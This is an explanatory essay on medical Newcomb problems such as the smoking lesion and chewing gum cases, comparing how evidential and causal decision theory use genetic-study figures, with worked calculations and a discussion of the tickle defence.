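# Medical Newcomb problems and the evidence of genetic studies

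## What is a medical Newcomb problem?

A medical Newcomb problem is a choice in which a common cause, usually a gene, produces both a disease and a tendency to perform some act, while the act itself has no effect on the disease. The usual example is smoking in an imagined world where it is harmless. Smokers there still get lung cancer more often than other people, because many of them carry a gene that leads to both the habit and the cancer. The problem is whether someone should smoke if she would enjoy it a little, dreads cancer, and has read about the gene but cannot test herself for it.

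In one medical Newcomb problem, lighting a cigarette cannot hurt a woman, but it puts her in a group in which cancer is common, and she may take that as bad news about her genes. Everything she knows about the relevant gene comes from a study of other people, and it is far from obvious when such a study bears on her own choice. The problem belongs to decision theory, the study of how a person should choose given what she believes and wants, and it derives from Newcomb's problem, an odder puzzle about two boxes.

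### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the older puzzle around 1960, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. You face a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1 million or nothing. You may take the opaque box alone or both boxes. A predictor has already examined you and guessed what you will do, and it put the million in the opaque box only if it foresaw that you would take that box alone. You know all this, and you know that the predictor is reliable. In the version that Yudkowsky (2010) gives in *Timeless Decision Theory*, you have watched it play a thousand such games against people like you without one mistake. Schmidtz and Wright (2008), in *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory*, use a predictor that is right only 90 percent of the time, and the puzzle is just as hard.

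One argument for taking only the opaque box is that people who did so have nearly always gone home with a million, while people who took both boxes have nearly always gone home with a thousand, and you can choose which group to join.

The rival argument is that you should take both boxes because the predictor has already acted. If the million is in the opaque box, taking both boxes gets you $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000. If the box is empty, taking both gets you $1,000 instead of nothing. Decision theorists call this dominance reasoning, because one option is better in every possible state of the world and your choice has no influence on which state that is. Schwarz, in the textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, adds a friend who helped to fill the boxes and has agreed to signal which choice would pay you more. She will signal that you should take both, whatever she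 saw go into the opaque box, so you know her advice before she gives it.

People who take one box defend their choice by pointing out that they end up rich. Schwarz illustrates the two-boxers' reply with two buttons labelled "dark" and "blonde". Anyone who presses the button that matches her hair colour gets a million dollars if she is blonde and a thousand if she is dark. Nearly everyone who presses "blonde" becomes a millionaire, but a dark-haired woman would gain nothing by copying them, because only blonde women can win the million.

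Professional philosophers remain divided over whether to take one box or both. In a 2020 survey, 39.0 percent of them chose both boxes and 31.2 percent chose one, according to the encyclopedia article *Newcomb's problem*. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, notes that fifty-seven years of debate have produced no consensus, and argues for taking both boxes whenever the predictor is well short of perfect.

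### Good news and good effects

This dispute produced two general theories of choice. Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the rule of choosing the option that would be the best news to learn you had chosen. It uses probabilities conditional on the option, such as the probability of getting the million given that you take only the opaque box. Causal decision theory (CDT) is the rule of choosing the option with the best expected effects, holding fixed whatever the option cannot influence. A follower of EDT takes only the opaque box, because doing so is evidence that it contains the million, while a follower of CDT takes both, because the choice cannot change what the boxes contain. Both theories average the values of the possible outcomes, but they differ on which probabilities should weight the average.

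The theories disagree only when an act is evidence of something it does not influence, and understanding such cases requires the idea of correlation. Two things are correlated when one is more common in the presence of the other than in its absence. Often this is because one causes the other, but not always. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives the example of a coin that may be weighted, though you don't know which way. If it lands heads, you have some evidence that the next toss will land heads too, although the first toss does not affect the second. The coin's weighting influences both tosses. It is a common cause, a factor that produces two effects and so makes them correlated though neither causes the other.

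In Newcomb's problem, your frame of mind at the time of the examination shapes both the predictor's guess and your later choice. A medical Newcomb problem replaces the frame of mind with a gene and the empty box with a disease. *The act* is the harmless and slightly pleasant option linked to the gene, such as smoking, and *refraining* is the alternative.

Calling refraining "one-boxing" can mislead, because the medical cases have no predictor and no prize set aside for people who abstain. The two choices are similar in that the person gives up a small sure gain in order to be in the luckier group. But because of the shared name, a reader who would take only the opaque box may feel bound to favour refraining too, before she has asked how the gene works or where the figures come from.

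### Careers, cigarettes and chewing gum

The first medical Newcomb problem appeared in Nozick's essay on Newcomb's problem. In it, a person may have inherited a gene for both a fatal disease and a taste for academic life. In Schmidtz and Wright's version, which they call Academic Disease, Joe knows that his father is either Stu, who died of an inheritable disease genetically linked to an academic bent, or Tom, who did not. Joe would rather be a scholar than an athlete, but he reasons that if he chooses athletics, he is less likely to be Stu's son and so less likely to fall ill. Nozick thought it would be wild to choose a career for that reason, because nothing Joe does can change who his father was.

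According to Schwarz, tobacco companies promoted the idea that a genetic disposition causes both the desire to smoke and cancer, after it became widely known in the 1950s that smokers get far more cancer than other people. In the smoking story, philosophers stipulate that this explanation is true. Stern calls the resulting world Big Tobacco's Dream, but the story is more commonly known as the smoking lesion. *Realistic Newcomb Problems* (Schwarz 2021) replaces the lesion with a gene variant. In this version, you are convinced that the variant causes smoking and cancer by separate mechanisms. You slightly prefer smoking to not smoking, and you strongly prefer health to cancer.

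The companies assumed that people who believed the story would keep smoking. But EDT seems to imply that they should stop, because smoking a cigarette is equally bad news whether it causes the cancer or only indicates the gene.

Schmidtz and Wright, who discuss the same idea as the "Fisher Smoking Hypothesis", point out that we know smoking is the right choice only because the story stipulates that it is harmless. Somebody who merely suspects that a gene explains the figures should abstain, because the pleasure of smoking is small compared with the risk that cigarettes kill. Readers of the story also have to set aside their knowledge that smoking is harmful, which Yudkowsky thought was a real handicap. He cites psychological research in which people given a syllogism often relied on common sense instead of logic. He therefore replaced cigarettes with something about which nobody has a settled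 medical opinion.

In his case, a study finds that 90 percent of people who chew gum die of throat abscesses before the age of 50, against 10 percent of people who don't. A second study finds that most gum-chewers carry a gene called CGTA. Among carriers, 89 percent of chewers and 99 percent of non-chewers die. Among people without the gene, the rates are 8 percent and 11 percent. Gum therefore helps a little in both groups, although the first study made it look harmful. A test-tube experiment explains the benefit by showing that the saliva produced by chewing gum can kill the bacteria that form the abscesses. The researchers suppose that natural selection has given carriers, who are highly susceptible to abscesses, a tendency to chew something that protects them.

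(The two studies don't quite fit together. No mixture of people dying at 89 and 8 percent could produce a group dying at 90 percent, and no mixture of 99 and 11 could produce 10. If nearly all chewers carried the gene and nearly all others lacked it, the totals would come close to 89 and 11, which is near enough for the purpose.)

Chewing gum is thus slightly beneficial here, but a friend who heard that you had decided to chew it would be alarmed, because carriers tend to chew gum. Yudkowsky calls the case by an older name, "Solomon's Problem", which comes from a 1978 story by Allan Gibbard and William Harper. In the story, King Solomon wants to send for another man's wife, and he knows that kings who do so are often overthrown. A lack of charisma causes the revolts and also makes kings more likely to send for other men's wives.

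### Why philosophers wanted such cases

Newcomb's problem is a poor way to choose between decision theories, because people disagree about the right answer even before they consider any theory. It also sounds like science fiction. Medical cases seemed to avoid both faults. The idea that a behaviour and an illness can share a cause is familiar, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy offers medical cases to readers who dismiss the original problem as unrealistic. More importantly, people's judgements about medical cases are much less divided. In the smoking lesion case, EDT appears to advise against smoking, and Schwarz writes that almost everyone agrees this advice is wrong. That makes the case a counterexample to EDT. It may also count against taking only the opaque box in Newcomb's problem, if the two problems have the same structure.

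Defenders of EDT reply with the tickle defence, which holds that a smoker who already feels the urge to smoke learns nothing more from smoking. Horwich, in *Decision Theory in Light of Newcomb's Problem* (online 2022), argues that our judgements about familiar choices don't settle the dispute between the two theories.

Nozick favoured taking both boxes, and he challenged people who disagreed to name a difference between Newcomb's problem and the genetic cases that would justify treating them differently. But he granted that the answer was less clear in Newcomb's problem, and he thought his own side owed an explanation of why. In a passage that Yudkowsky quotes at length, Nozick warned against "attempting to force a decision in an unclear case" by means of a similar clear one. Gibbard and Harper saw no structural difference between the cases. Yudkowsky thinks there is one, and he finds it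 by asking what a follower of CDT would want to do beforehand. Before the predictor examines her, she has every reason to resolve irrevocably to take only the opaque box, because the resolution would cause the predictor to fill it. She has no comparable reason to resolve to avoid gum, since no resolution can give her different genes.

### The two-boxing gene

*Two-boxing, smoking and chewing gum in Medical Newcomb problems* (Oesterheld, 2015), posted on the online forum LessWrong, describes a version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor, Omega, knows nothing about you except your genes. In this version, a study has shown that most people who take both boxes in problems like this one have a certain gene, and that people who take one box don't. Omega looks at your DNA and puts $1 million in the opaque box if you lack the gene. The other box holds $1,000.

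Oesterheld drew the causal diagram and noticed that Omega could be removed from it, since Omega only turns a gene into money. The remaining diagram has the same structure as the chewing-gum case. Taking the extra $1,000 corresponds to chewing, the two-boxing gene to CGTA, and the empty box to the abscess. The two cases also belong together under Yudkowsky's test, because no resolution, however early, changes anyone's DNA. Yet Oesterheld presumed that most of his readers would take only the opaque box, and he asked what could justify that choice for someone who would happily chew the gum. It is still disputed whether the study plays the same role as a simulation of you would.

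| Case | The act | The gene | Bad outcome | Source of the evidence | How the gene is said to influence the act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academic Disease | Becoming a scholar | One that Joe may have inherited from Stu | A fatal disease later in life | Family history, plus a known link between the disease and an academic bent | Through an inherited propensity for academic life |
| Smoking lesion | Smoking | A variant that causes both smoking and cancer | Lung cancer | A correlation between smoking and cancer, which the smoker puts down to the gene | Often left open; usually through a desire to smoke |
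| Chewing gum | Chewing gum | CGTA | Death from a throat abscess | Two studies with death rates, and a test-tube experiment | Through a tendency to chew that natural selection produced |
| Two-boxing gene | Taking both boxes | The "two-boxing gene" | An empty opaque box | A study linking the gene to choices in such problems | Unknown |

### What the stories leave open

The last two columns of the table are the vaguest, and much of the disagreement comes from readers who fill them in differently. One of Neal's conditions for a proper Newcomb's problem is that nothing you know about yourself, including how your deliberation is going, should change how likely you think it is that the predictor was right about you. The medical stories rarely guarantee this, so a reader has to decide for herself whether the study's figures apply to her.

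Medical Newcomb problems differ in how closely their evidence matches the choice being made. Yudkowsky's first study counted deaths among people who chew gum, presumably habitually, and people who don't. Applying the habitual chewers' death rate to one stick of gum, chosen after considering the death rates, takes a further assumption. Academic Disease includes no survey of career choices, only two possible fathers and a fact about heredity. Oesterheld's study comes closest, since it recorded what people chose in problems like yours.

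If the study's subjects had never heard of the gene, their situation differed from that of someone who has read about it. One commenter on Oesterheld's post argued that if almost all the subjects were bad at decision theory, or did not know the results, their choices are no longer the same kind of evidence about the commenter's own situation, so he can smoke. Oesterheld replied that he meant the subjects to be similar enough for the study to apply. The researchers might tell the subjects that an earlier study existed, so that they would face the same problem as later readers.

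Finally, the gene could act in different ways. It might produce a craving that its carrier can feel, or it might work more like a reflex and bypass deliberation. Yudkowsky writes only of a tendency to chew gum, which most readers will picture as a craving, and Oesterheld suspected that this is largely why chewing the gum seems safe. He deliberately left the gene in his own version mysterious. For all the story rules out, he remarked, it could make its carriers comfortable with causal decision theory, or affect how they interpret studies of this kind. Such a gene would influence the reasoning its carrier uses to decide what the study means for her.

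## How do evidential and causal decision theory use the study's figures?

Evidential and causal decision theory can recommend opposite choices given the same study and the same preferences. Cavalcanti (2009), in *Causation, decision theory, and Bell's theorem*, shows how they diverge with a short calculation for Fred, a smoker who faces the choice in the smoking lesion story. The gene that leads to both smoking and cancer occurs in 20 percent of smokers and 2 percent of non-smokers. Almost every carrier who lives long enough gets lung cancer, and almost nobody else does, so the calculation can treat having the gene and getting the cancer as the same thing.

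Fred values smoking at 1 and cancer at −100. If he gets cancer, the outcome is worth −99 to him if he smokes and −100 if he doesn't. If he stays healthy, it is worth 1 if he smokes and 0 if he doesn't.

### Fred's two calculations

Write P(gene | act) for the probability that Fred has the gene, given that he performs the act. Then:

EDT value of an act = P(gene | act) × (value of the act with cancer) + P(no gene | act) × (value of the act without cancer)

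Suppose Fred adopts the study's percentages as his own probabilities, a step that needs its own defence. The sums are:

- Smoking: 0.20 × (−99) + 0.80 × 1 = −19
- Refraining: 0.02 × (−100) + 0.98 × 0 = −2

According to EDT, then, he should refrain. CDT uses a single probability of having the gene, p, whichever act he is considering, because neither act can alter his genes:

CDT value of an act = p × (value of the act with cancer) + (1 − p) × (value of the act without cancer)

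- Smoking: p × (−99) + (1 − p) × 1 = 1 − 100p
- Refraining: p × (−100) + (1 − p) × 0 = −100p

CDT favours smoking by exactly 1 for every value of p, whether Fred is almost sure that he has the gene or almost sure that he doesn't.

The general formulas differ in the same single place. Causal decision theorists divide the possibilities into what David Lewis called dependency hypotheses, which are complete accounts of how the things an agent cares about depend causally on what he does. Fred has two, one in which he carries the gene and one in which he does not. If K stands for a dependency hypothesis and O for an outcome such as cancer, the two theories use these probabilities:

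- EDT: P(O | act) = the sum, over every K, of P(K | act) × P(O | act and K)
- CDT: P(O) for a given act = the sum, over every K, of P(K) × P(O | act and K)

EDT and CDT use the same utilities and the same chance of cancer given the act and the gene. They differ only in that EDT weights each hypothesis by its probability given the act, while CDT weights it by its unconditional probability.

The two theories therefore use different parts of the study. EDT uses the gap between how common the gene is among smokers and among non-smokers. Subtracting the EDT value of refraining from that of smoking gives 1 − 100 × (the gap), so EDT favours refraining whenever the gene is more than one percentage point more common among smokers. Fred's gap is 18 points, so smoking scores 17 units lower than refraining. In CDT the gap cancels out, and the theory uses the study's finding that the gene, not smoking,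 causes the cancer.

A follower of CDT accepts the study's percentages, so she agrees that a smoker is ten times as likely as a non-smoker to carry the gene, and she would bet accordingly on a stranger. Cavalcanti describes her as having two sets of probabilities, one for recording her evidence and one for guiding her choices. A larger study that confirmed the correlation would not change her choice, because she already expects it from her causal story. She would reconsider only if the new data did not fit that story.

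Someone who follows CDT can even treat their own smoking as bad news. Suppose that Fred follows CDT, notices that he is about to smoke, and raises p, his probability of having the gene, to 0.20. Smoking is now worth −19 to him, as in the EDT calculation. But he compares it with −20, the value of refraining at the same probability, whereas someone following EDT would compare it with −2, the value of refraining for a typical non-smoker.

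### "Why ain'cha rich?"

In Newcomb's problem, people who take one box like to ask people who take two: "If you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?" Neal turns this into a non-smoker's taunt to a smoker with cancer: "If you're so smart, why are ya dying?" The taunt has some basis in Fred's figures. Cavalcanti does not say how many people smoke, but suppose that 250 people in every 1,000 do. The population then looks like this:

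| | Smokers | Non-smokers |
|---|---|---|
| With the gene | 50 people, at −99 each | 15 people, at −100 each |
| Without the gene | 200 people, at 1 each | 735 people, at 0 each |
| Average | −19 | −2 |

In each row, the smokers are better off by 1. The average non-smoker is still much better off than the average smoker, but only because a fifth of the smokers are in the top row. Neal's smoker can answer that he is dying because he has the lesion, which is not his fault. Lewis replied similarly about Newcomb's problem, in a passage Cavalcanti quotes: "the riches were reserved for the irrational."

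The smoker can also reply, "You could have done better." By smoking, a non-smoker with the gene would have had −99 instead of −100, and one without it would have had 1 instead of 0. Each gave up a pleasure and got nothing for it. If Fred took a genetic test, he should smoke according to both theories whatever the result, because he would already know whether he had the gene, and smoking was evidence of nothing else. Refraining lets him avoid bad news about his genes, but *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* objects that there is little point in making your life worse to suppress evidence when what you care about is the cancer.

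Neither slogan would persuade a determined opponent, because each compares acts the way its own theory does. "Why ain'cha rich?" compares people who made different choices and lets their genes differ as well, as EDT does. "You could have done better" holds each person's genes fixed, as CDT does. Nearly everyone finds the second comparison the natural one in this case, which favours the smoker. The online essay *Did EDT get it right all along?* is an exception. It defends refraining, arguing that if your act still carries evidence about your health, you should use that evidence.

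### Seeing someone smoke and making someone smoke

Statisticians call a common cause such as Fred's gene a confounder when it distorts a comparison like the one in the bottom row of the table. They distinguish conditioning on an act from intervening to set it so that they can see the confounder's effect.

Conditioning on smoking means looking only at the cases in which someone smokes. Di Lavore and Román (2023), in *Evidential Decision Theory via Partial Markov Categories*, build EDT on this operation: they constrain a model of the situation so that the agent has performed a given act, and then calculate how well things turn out. Intervening means making someone smoke, whatever she would otherwise have done. In a causal diagram, an intervention erases every arrow into the act and leaves the rest unchanged. According to *Incorporating structural uncertainty in causal decision making* (2025),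 conditioning gives the average outcome among those who perform the act through natural processes, and intervening gives the average if the act were set for the whole population. The two averages differ when the act and the outcome have an uncontrolled common cause.

The smallest possible example appears in *A cubical formalisation of topos causal models* (2026), which contains a computer-checked proof that the two operations differ. Applied to smoking, the example is a world where everyone with the gene smokes and gets cancer, and nobody without it smokes or gets cancer. If you see a man smoke in this world, you can be certain that he will get cancer, but if you force a man to smoke, his chance of cancer stays at the frequency of the gene.

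A randomised trial is a large-scale intervention. Neal imagines one in which researchers assign people at random to smoke or not and find no difference in cancer rates. In the population tabulated above, 65 people in 1,000 have the gene, so about 6.5 percent of each group in such a trial would have it. Setting p to 0.065 in the CDT formula gives −5.5 for smoking and −6.5 for refraining.

Glymour and Meek argued in *Conditioning and Intervening* (1994) that much of the disagreement between the two theories is about whether to condition on an event, such as Fred's smoking, or on an action that brings the event about. Hitchcock's *Conditioning, intervening, and decision* takes up their proposal that CDT is best understood in terms of interventions on causal diagrams.

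Fred's own choice may not be an intervention in the technical sense, because an intervention on smoking has to come from outside the usual causes of smoking, and Fred's gene is one of those causes. Schwarz points out that the term can also cover things that nobody does, such as a random electromagnetic fluctuation that tips someone's decision but is outside the agent's control. Having EDT condition on interventions would normally make it give the same advice as CDT, because interventions are normally uncorrelated with whatever they don't affect. According to Stern, in *The Chances of Choices*, this can fail when the agent has "exotic evidence", meaning evidence about something further down the causal chain.

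### Imposing one theory on everybody

The table sorts people by what they did. A different way to compare the theories is to ask how a population would fare if everyone in it followed one of them. In June 2026, Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, complained that philosophers often say that one theory outperforms another without saying what performance is, and he proposed a measure. He began with a structural model of the smoking lesion, which is a list of equations stating what determines what:

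- G, whether a person has the lesion, depends on background factors such as her parents' genes.
- A, whether she smokes, depends on G and on other background factors.
- Y, whether she gets cancer, depends on G, on A and on further background factors.
- U, her utility, depends on A, on Y and on background factors such as how much she enjoys smoking.

In the model, smoking may or may not cause some cancer. An agent is one full set of values for the background factors. To work out what would have happened if an agent had smoked, Sjölander deletes the equation for A, sets A to "smokes" in the other equations, and recalculates. The agent's lesion status stays the same because A does not appear in the equation for G.

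Evidential decision theory (EDT) picks the act with the highest E(U | A = a), the average utility of the people who in fact perform act a. Causal decision theory (CDT) picks the act with the highest E(U(a)), the average utility that would result if everyone were made to perform a. Both theories rely on the agent's own beliefs about the population. For Fred's population, the EDT average is −19 for smoking and −2 for refraining, and the CDT average is −5.5 for smoking and −6.5 for refraining.

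Sjölander tests decision theories from the viewpoint of a policy-maker who can influence how people decide, for instance through education, and who wants the highest average utility. He scores a theory d by E(U(d)), the average utility if the whole population were made to follow d. He has to assume that each agent has correct beliefs about the quantity to be maximised under her theory, and that following a theory affects utility only through the act it leads to. The second assumption would be false if, for example, following CDT made people introspective and miserable.

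Under the first assumption, all followers of EDT choose the same act because they consult the same true average. All followers of CDT also choose the same act. Under the second assumption, a theory that leads everyone to the same act a scores E(U(a)). CDT selects the act with the highest E(U(a)), so it scores at least as well as EDT. If Fred's whole population had to follow EDT, they would all give up smoking and lose 1 unit each, and 65 people in every 1,000 would still get cancer.

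Sjölander also tests a "personal" decision theory, which does better than CDT. On this theory, an agent maximises her own counterfactual utility instead of the population's average. Suppose that smoking would make life good for 60 percent of people and bad for the rest, and that refraining would do the reverse. Under CDT everyone smokes and 60 percent have a good life, whereas everyone has a good life under the personal theory because each person does what suits her. Sjölander proves that, given his assumptions, no theory can do better than the personal one.

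That theorem is less impressive than it sounds, because assuming correct beliefs means that followers of the personal theory know exactly how each act would turn out for them, while followers of CDT know only averages. Cavalcanti's version of CDT already uses the agent's own probabilities, so a woman who knew that smoking would disagree with her could take that into account. Sjölander himself suspects that some philosophers have always understood CDT in this way. The difference between individual and average effects doesn't matter in Fred's case, since everyone there gains 1 unit from smoking.

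### Does the test beg the question?

A follower of EDT could object that the choice of score guarantees the result. The score E(U(d)) is an average under an intervention, which is the kind of quantity that CDT maximises by definition, so the proof that CDT beats EDT follows almost immediately.

The protest is only partly fair. A policy-maker who followed EDT would rank the two theories the same way. Her decree is not a symptom of anybody's genes, so the frequency of the gene is 6.5 percent whether her decree leads everyone to smoke or everyone to refrain. She too would compare −5.5 with −6.5. But EDT's defenders can deny that Fred is in her position. His choice may well be a symptom of his genes, so advice that suits a policy-maker doesn't automatically suit him.

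Once the decree in the test takes effect, the followers of EDT all refrain, and nobody's smoking depends on the gene any more. Oddly, they still refrain because of a correlation from the old population, in which smoking did depend on the gene. Sjölander admits that his assumption has a "touch of circularity", since the beliefs that determine people's acts have to match statistics about those same acts. He answers that the beliefs come first and the acts follow. That explains how the agents can reach a decision, but not why people who know that a decree has fixed their way of deciding should keep using the old figures.

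The same disagreement came up in the comments on *Did EDT get it right all along?*. The essay describes a powerful being who tosses a coin, creates you as someone who will take one box or someone who will take two, and fills the opaque box only in the one-box case. A commenter proposed a test much like Sjölander's, in which three gurus each get a matched pair of children, one from heads and one from tails, and each guru teaches a different decision theory. Every guru ends up with one rich pupil and one poor one, so the teaching doesn't affect which children get rich. The essay's author replied that if the gurus really changed how the children decide, the correlation with the coin would disappear, and the children would face a different problem.

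One can avoid the decree altogether and compare people who already follow each theory. In Sjölander's model the lesion has no influence on which theory a person follows, so 6.5 percent of both groups would have the gene. If the followers of EDT relied on the population's figures, they would refrain and average −6.5, while the followers of CDT would smoke and average −5.5. Sorted by theory and not by act, the people who ain't rich are the followers of EDT. They would also be wrong about themselves, since each would put her chance of having the gene at 2 percent. (A gene that changed which theory people follow would upset this comparison.)

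Other ways of comparing the theories favor neither. *Functional Decision Theory* (2017) considers what sort of agent would end up with the most utility if she faced Newcomb's problem and then the smoking lesion. It concludes that she would take only the opaque box and then smoke. Neither EDT nor CDT, as usually understood, recommends both choices. Sjölander's own ranking for Newcomb's problem depends on how strongly a person's decision theory influences the prediction.

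### Would EDT keep patients from their medicine?

Confounding is common in medicine, which gives critics of EDT a more practical objection. A comment on the online essay *What's Wrong with Evidential Decision Theory?* describes a doctor who prescribes a drug mainly to the sickest patients. Those who get the drug may then die more often than those who don't, even if it helps everyone who takes it. The commenter says this happens with HIV drugs. If EDT means choosing the option with the lower death rate, patients who followed it would refuse a treatment that could save them.

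EDT's defenders reply that no competent follower would do this. EDT's probabilities are conditional on the act and everything else the agent knows, as Neal also stresses. A doctor who has read the patient's chart should compare the death rates of treated and untreated patients with similar charts. Among equally sick patients, those who took the drug do better, so EDT favours the drug.

The reply needs more argument when nobody has observed the confounder. Another comment on the essay gives an example, with numbers that a third person corrected. A vaccine cuts the infection rate from 40 to 30 percent in a high-risk group, and from 11 to 9 percent among everyone else. The high-risk group makes up a fifth of the population but 85 percent of the vaccinated, so about 27 percent of vaccinated people become infected, against about 15 percent of unvaccinated people. A parent must decide whether to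 vaccinate a child whose risk group she doesn't know. If she thinks the child has a 20 percent chance of being at high risk whether or not she chooses the vaccine, the probability of infection is 13.2 percent with it and 16.8 percent without, so EDT recommends vaccination.

But this calculation gives the risk group the same weight for both options, just as CDT does with Fred's gene. EDT allows the parent to do this if her decision gives her no evidence about which group her child is in. Critics ask how she knows that, and suspect that she has relied on a causal model without admitting it. Vassend (2022), in *Sometimes It Is Better to Do Nothing*, calls the version of EDT that ignores confounders naive and the version that allows for them sophisticated. He warns that if followers of EDT may justify their probabilities in any way they like, the difference between EDT and CDT disappears.

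Vassend also argues that allowing for confounders is not always enough. Suppose your computer mostly works, and you know nothing about computers. Leaving it alone will not change its chance of working, and any attempt to repair it will lower that chance, so you should leave it alone. According to Vassend, EDT cannot represent this simple reasoning. If each option has some probability of being chosen, the overall chance that the computer works is an average of its chances given each option, so it can't equal the highest of them while the others are lower. EDT could still recommend leaving the computer alone, since the chance that it works could still be highest given that option, but Vassend's complaint is that EDT cannot express why that option is best.

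For Fred, the reply on EDT's behalf is sound but incomplete. He can't condition on his gene, because he hasn't been tested, and he can't borrow the parent's assumption, because the gene may be part of the reason he is tempted to smoke. He needs to know something else about himself that shrinks the 18-point gap to less than one point. *What's Wrong with Evidential Decision Theory?* suggests that his reason for refraining could do this. Not smoking because you can't stand tobacco is favorable evidence about your genes, but not smoking in order to avoid cancer isn't, since people who enjoy smoking and give it up would get cancer as often as those who carry on. Fred's study counted only smokers and non-smokers, so it has no separate figure for people who give up smoking despite enjoying it.

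## Does knowing your own desires make the study irrelevant?

Fred's study would be more useful to him if the researchers had also asked whether people felt a desire to smoke. Defenders of EDT argue that, once you sort people by this desire, smoking is no longer a sign of the gene. This argument is called the tickle defence, after an imaginary sensation. Suppose your left little finger tickles whenever the predictor in Newcomb's problem has put the million in the opaque box, and at no other time. Once you know whether your finger tickles, your choice gives you no further evidence about what is in the box. In the smoking story, the desire to smoke takes the place of the tickle.

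The argument goes as follows:

1. The gene leads people to smoke by giving them a desire to smoke, and in no other way.
2. Fred can tell whether he has this desire.
3. Among people who have the desire, smokers and non-smokers are equally likely to carry the gene. The same holds among people who lack it.
4. Fred knows which group he belongs to, so smoking would give him no further evidence about his genes, and EDT tells him to smoke.

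If T stands for having the desire, step 3 means that P(gene | smoking and T) = P(gene | refraining and T). The desire screens off the act from the gene, so once Fred knows about the desire, the act gives him no further information about the gene.

The counts below are invented, but they add up to the same population of 1,000 that the taunt about dying smokers used.

| | Smokers | Smokers with the gene | Non-smokers | Non-smokers with the gene |
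|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feel the desire | 200 | 50 (25%) | 60 | 15 (25%) |
| Don't feel it | 50 | 0 (0%) | 690 | 0 (0%) |
| Everyone | 250 | 50 (20%) | 750 | 15 (2%) |

The bottom row repeats the study's figures. In each of the other rows, the gene is equally common among smokers and non-smokers. The overall correlation exists only because most people who feel the desire smoke and most other people don't.

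Suppose Fred feels the desire. His EDT value for smoking is 0.25 × (−99) + 0.75 × 1 = −24, and his value for refraining is −25. Smoking is better by 1, as it is under CDT. Both values are lower than the −19 and −2 he started with, because the desire raises his chance of having the gene from 6.5 to 25 percent. The study is therefore still evidence about Fred's health, but it doesn't bear on whether he should smoke.

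With so much at stake, the screening off has to be almost exact. If just one of the 15 carriers who resisted the desire had given in to it, the gene would occur in 51 of 201 smokers in the top row and 14 of 59 non-smokers. If those are the true rates, the gap is 1.6 percentage points. Under EDT, Fred should again refrain, because any gap above one point is enough in his case.

### Why the gene should work through desires

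Ellery Eells gave a general argument for the first step in his 1982 book *Rational Decision and Causality*. In a passage quoted in Huttegger's *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* (2023), Eells assumes that a common cause can lead a rational person to an act only by giving her beliefs and desires that make the act the best one for her. He also assumes that she believes this herself. It therefore doesn't matter whether she feels anything like a craving. A full description of her beliefs and desires, which philosophers call a metatickle, screens off the act from the common cause.

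Khan (2023), in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*, writes out the derivation for a smoking gene, with T now standing for the metatickle:

- P(smoking | T and gene) = P(smoking | T and no gene), because the gene has no influence on the act except through her beliefs and desires.
- She knows her beliefs and desires, so for her P(T) = 1, and T can drop out: P(smoking | gene) = P(smoking | no gene).
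- Probabilistic independence runs in both directions, so P(gene | smoking) = P(gene | refraining).

These are her own probabilities, and the correlation in the population is unchanged. The derivation is short because nearly everything is in the premises. *Chocolate Ice Cream After All?*, an online essay, objects that the tickle defence doesn't apply to the standard medical version of Solomon's Problem and is trivial in the versions where it does apply. The charge of triviality seems fair as far as the logic goes. But people who use the smoking lesion against EDT have often overlooked the premises, so it is worth asking whether those premises are true.

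Ahmed, in *Evidence, Decision and Causality*, a 2014 book that defends EDT, calls the premises "mental causation" and "transparency". Mental causation means that the gene produces the act only through the agent's current beliefs and desires. Transparency means that she knows enough about those beliefs and desires for her choice to tell her nothing new about them. In support of mental causation, Ahmed points out that we are familiar with causes of this kind. Smoking is thought to strengthen the desire to smoke by activating the brain's reward pathway, and a lesion could plausibly do something similar. (Eells and Ahmed both set aside genes that change how a person gets from her beliefs and desires to a choice.)

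### When people don't do what they decided

Bas van Fraassen suggested a case in which a common cause also influences whether people carry out their decisions. In the smoking version, a carrier who had decided against a cigarette might light one anyway. A woman who knew everything about her desires could then still learn something about her genes from seeing herself smoke.

Van Fraassen's original case was a prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two prisoners gets a shorter sentence by confessing, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither confesses than if both do. Each thinks that he might slip and do the opposite of what he chose, and that the other prisoner tends to slip when he himself does. As *Impartiality and Causal Decision Theory* explains, the slips don't come from a prisoner's beliefs, desires or deliberation, so even full knowledge of those can't screen off his act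 from the other prisoner's.

This case led Richard Jeffrey, the founder of modern EDT, to give up a revision of his theory. He had proposed that you should choose an option only if it would still look best assuming you had finally decided on it. Sobel (1986), in *Metatickles and Ratificationism*, agrees that the case refutes the proposal but doubts that it is realistic. A stroke or a dose of truth serum could stop a prisoner from doing what he had decided to do, but it is hard to see why he would expect this to happen to both prisoners or to neither. The smoking version is more realistic, because a single gene could easily cause both absent-minded smoking and cancer.

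Ahmed replies that a person with unreliable hands chooses between trying to smoke and not trying, rather than between smoking and not smoking. Smoking itself may be a sign of the gene, but trying to smoke isn't, so according to EDT, she should try. Schwarz discusses the reply in *Realistic Newcomb Problems (EDC, ch.4)* and thinks it is right, although he rejects much of Ahmed's chapter. The reply makes the study harder to use, because Fred's researchers counted people who smoked, and the gene may be more or less common among people who tried to smoke.

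### How well does Fred have to know himself?

Transparency is the more doubtful premise. In a 1981 paper that Huttegger quotes, David Lewis granted that the tickle defence works for a fully rational agent, if full rationality includes self-knowledge. But he thought that "decision theory should not be limited to apply only to the fully rational agent". A partly rational person also needs advice, and she might be unable to tell how strong her desires are until she acts.

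The table shows how sure Fred would need to be of his own desire before EDT favored smoking. Suppose he is 95 percent sure that he has the desire, and expects people with and without it to smoke at the rates shown. Smoking would make him 99.5 percent sure of the desire, and refraining would make him only 82 percent sure. Since a quarter of the people with the desire carry the gene, the difference in risk between smoking and refraining is about 4.3 percentage points, and under EDT he should refrain. If he starts out 99 percent sure, the difference is just under one point, and under EDT he should smoke. Few people could claim that much certainty about a vague or mixed desire, though someone with a strong craving could.

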